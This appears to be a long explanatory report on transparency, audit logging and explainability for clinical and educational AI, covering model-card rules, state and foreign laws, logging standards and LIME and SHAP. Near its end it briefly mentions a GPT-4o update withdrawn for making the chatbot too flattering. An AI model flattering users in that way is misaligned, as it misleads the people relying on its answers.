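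The 31 attributes fell into nine groups. The entries on the right are invented examples of what a card for the sepsis model might have contained.

| Group | Possible entry for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Details and output | The record supplier built and funded it; it gives a risk from 0 to 1 |
| Purpose | Early warning of sepsis in adult inpatients, for nurses and doctors |
| Uses to avoid | Children; ruling sepsis out |
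| Development data and inputs | 400,000 admissions at six hospitals; it uses age but not race |
| Fairness | The developers compared missed cases by sex and ethnic group |
| External validation | A university tested it at two other hospitals |
| Performance | About seven in ten patients who scored near 0.71 developed sepsis |
| Maintenance | The supplier checks its accuracy every three months |
| Updates | A new version each July, after tests on recent patients |

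The idea came from the first "Model Facts" label, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation made for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. The institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes that HTI-1 cited the label several times. The institute later revised the label to fit the new requirements.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage each tool's risks. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, lists the qualities they had to consider: validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Intelligibility is close to explainability, but developers did not have to guarantee that a clinician would understand each output.

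A model card is a form of transparency, so the card above would not explain the score of 0.71 or show who dismissed the alert. But if the external validation reported on the card had shown that the model missed many cases after surgery, the hospital might have set a lower alarm threshold on that ward.

The rule also had a large gap. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) points out that the rule did not cover every tool that a customer connected to its records. If a hospital bought its sepsis model from another company, the developer of the records software might have no duty to describe the model, even though its score appeared in the same window as the rest of the record.

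### Why did the government remove it?

ONC published its proposal to remove the model cards on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or carry out the risk management.

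The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition, in line with two executive orders on deregulation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a site about AI in medicine, gives the reasons for removing the model cards. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. HHS expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, not from removing model cards alone.

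Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal a risk of bias, for example when a developer has trained a tool on patients unlike those it will serve. The American College of Physicians (ACP (2026)) warned that less clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and increase the cost of liability. It suggested that ONC develop a different, risk-based framework if it found the existing one flawed. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for health record developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not single out the cards.

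Some commenters, and Craige in his essay, argued that ONC had looked at the wrong readers. They saw the cards as mainly for the people who buy, approve and monitor software. A procurement committee might read a card closely once and never open it on a ward. If so, clinicians' lack of interest is weak evidence that the cards were useless. But clinicians' use is partly a fair test, because HHS emphasised when it announced HTI-1 in 2023 that clinical users would be able to assess the algorithms behind their decisions. The cards had done badly on that test, though they had been available for only a short time. ONC could have dropped the display on the ward and kept the disclosure to hospitals, which would have met its objection about clinicians but not its concern about cost.

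The old requirement applies until its removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting them in the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. It also advises hospitals to monitor their tools and record which alerts staff override. A large teaching hospital can probably do this, but a small rural one may have no AI committee to write the questions and little power to insist on answers. Each hospital will also be asking in its own format. Craige says this shifts the burden onto the buyer. He would have kept the cards and made them machine-readable, so that a hospital could check automatically when a model's details changed.

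ONC's argument that other rules cover safety is only partly convincing. FDA reviews devices, but decision support that meets the four criteria is not a device, and Craige adds that tools hospitals develop themselves often fall outside FDA's control too. He also cites a 2025 analysis which found that, even for devices, most public summaries of cleared AI products lacked details on study design, sample size and patients' demographics. Developers who claim FDA's exemption still have a reason to disclose intended use, population, inputs and validation, because FDA recommends disclosing them under the fourth criterion. Some of the card's contents will therefore remain available for those tools, though not in a standard form.

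The discrimination rule also depends on disclosures that ONC is dropping as a requirement. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required developers to disclose the use of such data. Without that requirement, hospitals still have to make these efforts but are no longer entitled to the information from developers.

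Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that a civil liberties group obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved some of the rest, raising the figure to 84%. No model card would have contained these approval rates, because they come from records made after deployment. The pilot is therefore a better argument for traceability than for model cards.

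### What do California and Colorado require?

State laws come closer to the European approach because they give rights to the person affected and cover both health and education. California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These decisions include whether someone receives healthcare, enters an academic programme, earns an educational credential, or is suspended or expelled.

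The business must tell people in advance that it plans to use the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards, they can ask for a plain-language explanation of the technology's logic and how the business used the output. The explanation must let them understand how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them. Read literally, this means the explanation must be somewhat faithful to the actual processing, much like the "actually applied" wording used by the EU's highest court, but the business may withhold trade secrets.

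The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As with FDA's fourth criterion, the exemption depends partly on a person's ability to understand the output. If an examiner meets these conditions, the student with 17 marks has no right under the rules to learn what the model did. If plausible comments have misled the examiner, the board may wrongly conclude that it is exempt.

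The second limit is that the privacy law behind the rules covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, which excludes public universities, state schools and non-profit hospitals. It also exempts much of the medical information that other privacy laws protect. The rules are therefore much more likely to apply to a commercial college that rejects applicants by algorithm than to the exam board or the sepsis ward.

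In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have required organisations to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, including how far the AI contributed and what data it used. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature passed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

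The replacement drops the general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and the required risk programmes and impact assessments. When automated technology materially influences an adverse decision about education, healthcare or certain other services, the organisation must still give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role within 30 days. The person can also seek to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Because "materially influences" is broader than California's "substantially replaces", an examiner's signature would not necessarily defeat the student's claim. The sepsis patient's claim would be weaker because the law mainly concerns who gets a service and on what terms, and a doctor's bedside judgement doesn't fit that description well.

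### How do other countries approach it?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both running examples more directly than European law does. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes medical devices and the evaluation of pupils up to the end of secondary school. Businesses that supply high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, as far as this is technically possible. The Act also states as a principle that people affected by AI should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria. This principle covers the sepsis patient, who has no right to such an explanation under the EU AI Act.

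The qualification about technical possibility makes this requirement much weaker. A supplier could say that nobody can extract the main criteria from its neural network, and that claim would be more believable for a more opaque model. Enforcement is also mild for now. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's data protection rules when it left the Union but has since loosened those on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in many more circumstances. They must give the people affected information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits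 remain for health data and other sensitive information. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts don't have to follow the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling on what that means.

The new law makes it easier for a British exam board to justify marking essays by model alone, but a student can still demand a human review. That may be more useful to her than an explanation, if the reviewer marks the essay afresh and doesn't just read the model's comments. These safeguards would not cover the sepsis case because a doctor made the decision.

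The Canadian province of Quebec has one of the most explicit duties to explain automated decisions. Since September 2023, businesses and public bodies there, including public hospitals and schools, have had to tell people when they make a decision about them exclusively by automated means. On request, they must also disclose the personal information they used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The law has no exception for models that are hard to explain. If length led to the mark of 17, a comment about the second paragraph would not satisfy the law. These duties don't apply when a human takes a real part in the decision, so they wouldn't help the sepsis patient either.

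The table shows the main duties and rights in these places, with the EU's right to an explanation for comparison.

| Rule | Who is owed it | What they are owed | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Clinicians | Enough information to review the basis for a recommendation | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | Now |
| HTI-1 model cards | Users of certified record software | 31 attributes of each predictive tool | Developers of that software, for tools they supply | 1 January 2025 to 28 December 2026 |
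| US healthcare discrimination rule | Patients | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funds | Since May 2025 |
| California's automated decision rules | People subject to a significant automated decision | Notice, the logic, and how the business used the output | Larger for-profit businesses | By 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision | A description of the decision and the technology's role | Organisations that use the technology | From 1 January 2027 |
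| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People whom high-impact AI affects | The main criteria, as far as technically possible | Businesses that supply the AI | Since 22 January 2026, with fines delayed |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a way to contest | The organisation that decides | Since 5 February 2026 |
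| Quebec's privacy laws | People subject to an exclusively automated decision | The reasons, principal factors and parameters, on request | Businesses and public bodies | Since September 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | From 2 December 2027 |

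## How is an AI-assisted decision traced afterwards?

The EU's duty to keep logs leaves most of their contents open, so hospitals, exam boards and their suppliers have to decide what to record. A good test is whether someone who wasn't there could use the log to answer a complaint. For that, a trace has to cover:

- where the training data came from
- the model's version and settings
- the input, exactly as the model received it
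- the output
- what the user saw
- what the user did
- any later changes to the model.

Hospitals already log who opened which patient's record. According to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025), these logs don't capture the use of AI models, and no widely adopted standard does. The paper proposes a standard called MedLog, modelled on the system computers have long used to log technical events. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The researchers tried it in Switzerland, Vietnam and two American cities. The two invented records below are loosely based on its fields.

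### How would a hospital use a log to answer a complaint?

This record covers the sepsis alert at 03:10. The right-hand column gives what an investigator could not establish if the field were missing.

| Field | Entry | What would be lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Record 88213; inputs fetched at 03:10:02, model run at 03:10:04 | Whether the score came before the patient got worse |
| Model | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of the model file | Which model to rerun, and what data it learned from |
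| Settings | Alarm threshold 0.60; no repeat alerts for six hours after a dismissal | Why staff did or didn't get an alert |
| Run by | Automatic job, every fifteen minutes | Whether anyone had asked for the score |
| Patient | Coded patient number, surgical ward | Whose score it was |
| Inputs | Lactate 3.2 mmol/L (taken at 02:20, first report); pulse 118; systolic pressure 98; temperature 38.1 °C; white cell count missing, average used | What information the model had |
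| Output | 0.71 | Whether the score passed the threshold |
| Shown to staff | "High risk of sepsis (0.71)", on the nurse's phone at 03:10 | Whether staff knew what the model had found |
| Staff actions | Nurse opened it at 03:11; doctor dismissed it at 03:31, "fast pulse due to pain" | Who decided, when, and for what reason |
| Later events | Laboratory corrected lactate to 4.8 at 05:00; intensive care at 11:40 | Whether later information changed the picture |

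Missing inputs, like the white cell count in this log, are a common problem. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which FDA (2024) authorised, uses up to 22 inputs from the patient's record. FDA requires makers of such software to test what happens when inputs are missing. If the log doesn't record that a value was substituted, an investigator may assume that the model had a real measurement.

Suppose the family complains that staff ignored a warning. The investigator first checks the time, output and threshold, and finds that the model issued the alert eight and a half hours before the patient reached intensive care. The next two fields show that the nurse opened the alert within about a minute, and that the doctor dismissed it after twenty minutes and gave a reason.

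The investigator then asks how strong the warning was. Rerunning version 4.2 with the logged lactate of 3.2 gives 0.71, the same score as before. If the log had no inputs, an engineer would have to take them from the patient's record, which now contains the corrected lactate of 4.8. The model would then give, say, 0.84, and the hospital might blame the doctor for overriding a stronger warning than the one that arrived.

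The family also asks why nobody came back. The model ran every fifteen minutes, so the investigator checks the later records. At 05:10, with the corrected lactate, the score was 0.84, but the field for what staff saw is empty. Under the system's settings, the doctor's dismissal had silenced further alerts until 09:31. The doctor made a mistake, and the silencing rule kept anyone from catching it. A hospital that logged only its alerts, and not every score, would not have discovered this.

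BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, has rules for withholding alarms. It sends none for a set period after each alarm, and the period is longer if the patient remains at high risk. Noori and colleagues logged the model and found that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the team stopped sending doctors those alarms. Anyone who investigates a death in that first hour will need to know about this rule and the date it took effect.

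Finally, the family may ask whether the model was suitable for a patient who had just had an operation. The model's version number can be used to find the records of its training data, which might show that the developers had left out such patients.

### How would an exam board use a log to answer an appeal?

The record for the essay looks similar, but it also needs the marking scheme.

| Field | Entry | What would be lost without it |
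|---|---|---|
| Event | Record 20417; marked on 18 June at 22:40 | Which model and rules applied at the time |
| Model | Version 3.1, on the supplier's servers, with a fingerprint of the file | Which model to rerun |
| Marking scheme | Question 3, second edition | Whether the model had the right criteria |
| Candidate | Coded candidate number | Whose mark it was |
| Input | Four scanned pages, and the 640 words the software read from them | Whether the model marked the whole essay |
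| Output | 17 out of 30, and a comment about the second paragraph | Whether anyone changed the mark afterwards |
| Shown to the examiner | The scan, the proposed mark and the comment | Whether the examiner knew the model's mark before judging |
| Examiner's action | Opened on 20 June at 09:14:10; confirmed 17 at 09:14:41 | Whether a person really checked the mark |
| Later changes | Supplier replaced version 3.1 on 10 July and kept no copy | Whether a rerun is possible |

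When the student appeals in August, the board can quickly answer some of her questions. The scan has as many pages as her answer booklet, so the scanner didn't miss any, and the model used the correct edition of the marking scheme.

She also asked about human review. The examiner confirmed the mark after 31 seconds, which is too short to read 640 words. This could matter legally, because some of her rights depend on whether a person genuinely decided the mark. The timing isn't conclusive, since the examiner might have read the essay on paper earlier, but it is a good reason to have someone mark it again. She could not have made this argument if the log had recorded only "confirmed by examiner".

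The board still can't tell her whether the comment explains her mark, because it would need version 3.1 to check, and nobody kept that file. The board could use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy is the right one, but not to recreate the file.

### How do registries and tamper-evident logs work?

A model registry would have prevented this loss. It numbers every version of a model and stores the model file with its code, settings, test results and dates of use. Engineers also need to keep the software that runs the model, because a newer version of that software can produce slightly different results.

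Data lineage records each step from the original source of the data to the finished training set. For the sepsis model, it might start with six hospitals' records, list the removal of duplicates and the exclusion of surgical patients, and end with the dataset for version 4.2. The AI Act's article on data governance, which Eduverse reproduces, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the origin of their data and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. W3C PROV, a general web standard, describes such records in terms of things, the activities that produced them and the people or software responsible. MedLog's records fit this format.

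A log is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has changed it. In MedLog, software sends each message to a collector through a write-only channel. The first message goes out when the model starts, so a record exists even if it crashes.

Other logs use a hash chain, which makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data changes the hash. Each record includes the hash of the one before it. Suppose someone edits record 88213 so that the doctor's reason reads "examined, no signs of infection". The record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 88214. To hide this, the editor would have to recalculate every later record. If the hospital sends the latest hash to an outside body each night, even that would fail, because the recalculated hashes wouldn't match the ones already sent. But a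 hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

### Which logging standards exist?

Hospitals increasingly exchange data in FHIR, a format from the standards organisation HL7. Two kinds of FHIR record help trace a decision. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* records who did what, where, when and why, for example that a nurse opened an alert at 03:11. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data was produced, for example that version 4.2 of a model calculated a score of 0.71 from a particular lactate result.

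HL7 expects every system involved in an event to record its own AuditEvent. These overlapping records are useful because a missing one can reveal a problem. If the sepsis server recorded sending an alert but the phone system recorded nothing, the nurse may never have received it. HL7 also advises that an AuditEvent point to a specific version of the data. Otherwise, the reference to the patient's lactate could lead to the corrected 4.8 instead of the original 3.2.

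A newer guide, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, deals with AI directly. Its current working version requires a label on all data that AI has influenced. The label does not include how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An optional Provenance record can add the model's version, its model card, the prompt, the patient data the model received and the person who checked the output. A hospital could therefore follow the guide and still have only a label to show the family, though regulations or hospital policies can require more. HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026), a draft from June, adapts AuditEvent to record that an AI system was run.

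Schools and universities have two comparable standards, although both are mainly for studying how people learn. xAPI stores activity as short statements with an actor, a verb and an object, such as "essay marker scored essay 20417", plus a result and a time. To correct a mistaken statement, a system adds another that cancels it, so the original stays on record. Caliper, from the education technology consortium 1EdTech, defines standard events, including a grading event that links a student's attempt to the score and to the person or program that gave it. Neither standard has a dedicated field for a prompt or the edition of a marking scheme. Suppliers can add these as extensions but may do so differently, so an exam board would be wise to specify the extensions in its contract.

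A general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is being developed. DIN, the German standards body, describes it in *Artificial intelligence* as covering common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, is meant to support the AI Act. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, this draft covers how to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions should contain. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was open for comment. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. That would give exam boards and their suppliers less than six months before the AI Act's duties for education begin.

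### How can a model change and remain traceable?

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But FDA can approve specific changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the changes, their possible effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

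The sepsis model's plan might allow retraining once a year, provided that the new version detects at least as many cases as the old one in a set of patients reserved for testing. If version 4.3 passed this test, the company could release it without asking FDA again.

These plans help investigators because they create a public and predictable history of changes. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA recommended that the labelling describe each change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will be informed of changes, for instance through a version history. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version. The labelling should also cover site-specific changes, because a plan may let a model adapt differently in each hospital. In that case "version 4.3" could refer to two different models, and the log would need to record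 which one a hospital was using.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, shows a plan in use. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy, and the developers compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients. Such comparisons give manufacturers a reason to keep old versions, or at least their test results. But the guidance mainly addresses whether the next version is safe, so a hospital that wants to rerun last year's model should get the supplier to promise to keep it.

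Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that regulators have said what manufacturers must do but not what kind of audit trail would satisfy them. They built a system that retrains a model, tests it, and records the amount of training data, the performance, the drift (how far new patients' data differ from the old) and a decision on release. They ran it through eleven assessments of a sepsis model:

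| Assessment | What happened | Share of sepsis cases detected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | New patients from the same hospital | 72% to 75% | Approve |
| 7 | Data from another hospital; moderate drift | 81% | Approve with conditions |
| 8 | Detection fell about two percentage points below the original | 70% | Send to clinicians for review |
| 9 | A small batch of extreme data | 70% | Approve, with an alarm about the model already in use |
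| 10 | Clean data again | 82% | Approve |
| 11 | Badly corrupted data | 43% | Reject, with an alarm about the model already in use |

The experiment used later assessments designed to trigger different decisions, and its thresholds were only illustrative. It therefore shows that such a record is workable, but not that it would catch most problems in a real hospital. Still, a table like this would let an investigator see why a company released one version and held back another.

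The AI Act also allows changes that a provider has planned in advance, and the instructions for high-risk systems must list them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the EU's planned revision of device law would introduce similar plans, but only for changes that the manufacturer could foresee when it applied. FDA's public database shows whether a device has such a plan. The entry for IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis risk, lists none (FDA, 2025).

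### What do generative systems add?

Suppose the exam board replaces its essay marker with a general-purpose language model. Besides the essay, the input now includes the board's instructions (the prompt), the marking scheme, and perhaps a few marked essays that the software retrieves from a database for comparison. Retrieving different examples for two students might be enough to make their marks differ. The board therefore has to log the full prompt and the exact documents, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

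Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, note that current systems for generating exam questions don't record prompts, settings and reviewers' decisions in a standard way, so a university can't trace how a question came about. They designed a standard record of these details and tried it on 500 computer science questions. The record also supports a traffic-light system that approves a question, sends it to a person or rejects it.

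Agents carry out several steps and use other software, so they need a record for each step. For example, a hospital agent might look up a patient's laboratory results, search for a treatment guideline and draft an order for antibiotics. If the laboratory lookup returns yesterday's results, the order might be wrong but still look sensible. An investigator can then find the error only if the log contains the lookup and what it returned. MedLog gives the whole task one identifier and lets each step refer to the one before it, so that an investigator can reconstruct the sequence.

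MedLog makes these detailed traces optional, and hospitals can collect them for a random sample of cases or when a risk score is high. This is reasonable for monitoring a system's general performance but much less useful for answering complaints, since the patient who complains may not be in the sample.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Many choose words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic can change an answer. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that read patients' notes to check whether sepsis care had met a national standard. The software ran each question several times. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection. When it had to judge whether a note showed that a patient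 had already left hospital, at least one answer differed from the others for 36.6% of those patients.

A single rerun therefore proves little, because if the board reruns the student's essay once and gets 17 again, the match may be luck. If it reruns the essay 100 times and gets 17 in 60 cases, 18 in 25 and 19 in 15, it knows that her university place depended partly on chance. This is a stronger ground for appeal than anything in the model's comment. The board can't learn this from the original log, which contains only one of the possible marks.

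Rerunning a case also requires access to the same version of the model. Suppliers of language models regularly retire old versions, and some product names always refer to the latest one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The name stayed the same, so a log with only "GPT-4o" in it would not show which version produced an answer.

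An exam board can partly protect itself against model changes by using a dated version, where the supplier offers one, and asking for continued access until the appeals period ends. It can also have the model mark the same fifty old essays every morning and log the marks, since a sudden shift would reveal an unannounced change. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, the board can keep a copy. If the supplier offers none of these options, the board should assume that it will not be able to replay a decision and keep a human marker's independent judgement on file.

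### What are the limits of a log?

Even a perfect log doesn't establish why a system produced an output. MedLog has a place for feature attributions and a model's written reasoning, but these records only show what explanation the system produced at the time, which may not reflect how it reached the output.

Large numbers of records can still offer clues. In Bern, BEACON's average logged risk score for patients who were about to suffer circulatory failure fell from 0.18 when their last lactate test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model seemed to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Staff might have found the low scores reassuring when they reflected old data. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it to be minor, but they had excluded cases with missing measurements, where it was likely to be worst. Similarly,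 even without the old model, the exam board could compare the marks and word counts of all its June essays and discover that length predicts marks almost perfectly. This would be a strong reason for suspicion but not quite proof, because good essays might also tend to be longer.

Logging conflicts more directly with privacy. Useful logs include health data and students' work, and under European law organisations should keep personal data no longer than necessary. Detailed logs can also help attackers copy a model or work out whose data it was trained on. MedLog can reduce the risk by storing references to patient data instead of the data itself, but the trace then depends on another system keeping the right version. A hash chain also makes deletion harder. One solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside, so the hospital can later delete the data without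 breaking the chain.

Storage is less of a problem for simple models. A hospital that scores each of its 500 patients every fifteen minutes would create about 17.5 million records a year. At two kilobytes each, they would fit on a cheap memory stick. Images and agents' traces take much more space, so Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries for a long time and details for a shorter one. For investigating complaints, it would make more sense to keep the details until the time limit for legal claims has passed in any case where staff overrode the system or the patient came to harm.

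Logs can also be used to monitor staff. The 31 seconds that help the student could also be used in the examiner's performance review, and a hospital could rank doctors by how often they dismiss alerts. Such rankings would be unfair without context. In the Vietnamese trial of MedLog, which tested alerts for worsening tetanus, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. Doctors who expect to be ranked may also accept alerts they disagree with, or enter whatever reason attracts the least attention, which would make the log less accurate.

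Under HL7's current standard, audit records are meant for security, privacy and records staff, not for direct use by clinicians or patients. HL7's draft of the next version would let patients and clinicians see who has done what, with tight controls and some details hidden. That would help the family, who would otherwise depend on the hospital to read its own log and tell them what it found.

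## Do feature scores and heatmaps show what a model used?

The hospital's software might display "lactate +0.30, blood pressure +0.12, age +0.05" next to the score of 0.71. A program that reads X-rays might colour part of a lung red. Such displays often contain real information about the model, but a doctor can't tell how much from the display alone. Some popular methods have failed simple tests of faithfulness. Others accurately measure something slightly different from what the doctor wanted to know.

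### How does LIME explain a score?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It can explain a model by running it, without access to its inner workings. To explain the 0.71, LIME would take the patient's values from 03:10 and make several thousand altered copies, for example with a slightly higher lactate or a slower pulse. It would run the sepsis model on every copy. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily, and give the weights in that sum as the explanation.

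More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x′ is an altered copy, and π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the real patient. The first part therefore measures how badly g imitates f near this patient. The second part, Ω(g), penalizes g for using many inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

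Someone has to decide what "close" means, and that decision can change the explanation even when the model and the patient stay the same. Suppose the sepsis model's risk barely changes with lactate up to 3, climbs steeply between 3 and 4, and then levels off. Our patient's lactate is 3.2. If LIME counts only very similar copies, it measures the steep part of the curve and gives lactate a large weight. If it also counts copies with a lactate of 1 or 6, it averages in the flat parts and the weight shrinks.

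Palikhe and colleagues point out that LIME's weights may not sum to the model's output, and that LIME can give a score to a feature that is absent from the input.

### How do Shapley values divide up a risk?

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each input a score so that the scores add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk and that of a reference patient. It divides the difference among the inputs using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another.

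The score for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. There are n inputs, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's real values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is how much the output changes when input i joins the group. The first bracket weights each group so that the sum equals the average of this change over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one.

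A simplified risk model has two inputs, age and lactate. It returns 0.10 for a younger patient with normal lactate, 0.30 with raised lactate alone, 0.15 with old age alone, and 0.45 with both. The patient in this example is old and has raised lactate. The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half.

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
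| Age first, then lactate | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Lactate gets 0.25 and age gets 0.10, which together make up the 0.35 gap between 0.10 and 0.45. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the two factors combined, which a doctor might want to know. On its own, raised lactate adds 0.20 and old age adds 0.05. The other 0.10 appears only when a patient has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

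If we compare the same patient with a younger reference patient who also has raised lactate, the reference risk becomes 0.30. Changing lactate from the reference value to the patient's value doesn't change the risk, because it is raised in both, so lactate gets 0. Age gets 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

Both answers are correct. The first explains why this patient is at higher risk than a younger person with normal lactate, and the second explains why she is at higher risk than a younger person with the same lactate. A doctor who sees only "lactate 0, age +0.15" could easily conclude that the model ignores lactate. A supplier worried about complaints of age discrimination would have reason to prefer the first reference, under which age accounts for less than a third of the difference. Any display of Shapley values should therefore state the reference, ideally in words such as "compared with the average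 patient on this ward".

Calculating the scores exactly takes four runs of a model with two inputs, but more than four million runs with 22 inputs, the maximum for the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Software therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample. It also has to fill in the inputs it leaves out, often with values from other patients. This can produce implausible combinations, such as very low blood pressure with the other vital signs of a healthy athlete.

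### What if nobody did the test?

The sepsis log recorded that the patient's white cell count was missing and that the software had used an average instead. SHAP could still give the missing count a score. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution and measures how common it is.

The model in this experiment predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Because all 307 participants had complete data, Kamalov could hide the results of any combination of four costly tests (an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid analysis and a genetic test), calculate the explanation, and then restore them to see what changed.

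On average, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to test results the model had not received, depending on how the software handled missing values. When all four tests were missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. Filling in an average value and adding a flag to mark it as missing worked best overall, but some attribution still went to missing tests.

The choice of reference also mattered here. When the software filled gaps with averages and the reference was the average patient, phantom attribution was exactly zero, because the substitute and the reference were the same number, as with lactate in the second calculation above. When Kamalov filled gaps the same way but used a sample of real patients as the reference, phantom attribution was 17.8%, and a supplier could truthfully report either figure.

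Kamalov treats any attribution to a missing test as unfaithful. Such a score may still accurately describe the computation, because the model did use the substitute value. But a doctor who reads "amyloid scan +0.08" will assume that someone scanned the patient. A label such as "not measured, average used" would prevent that false impression.

Instead of the numbers, hospitals may show doctors a short report that a language model has written from them. Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 such reports. When the prompt did not list the missing tests, reports from the three open-weight models mentioned only 48% of them, and listing them raised this to 88%. The reports were much worse at advising whether a missing test was worth ordering. Under the first three sets of instructions, the open-weight models' statements about whether a result would change the prediction were right only 27%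 to 41% of the time. In a fourth condition, software checked each statement against the prediction model and sent the wrong ones back for revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model.

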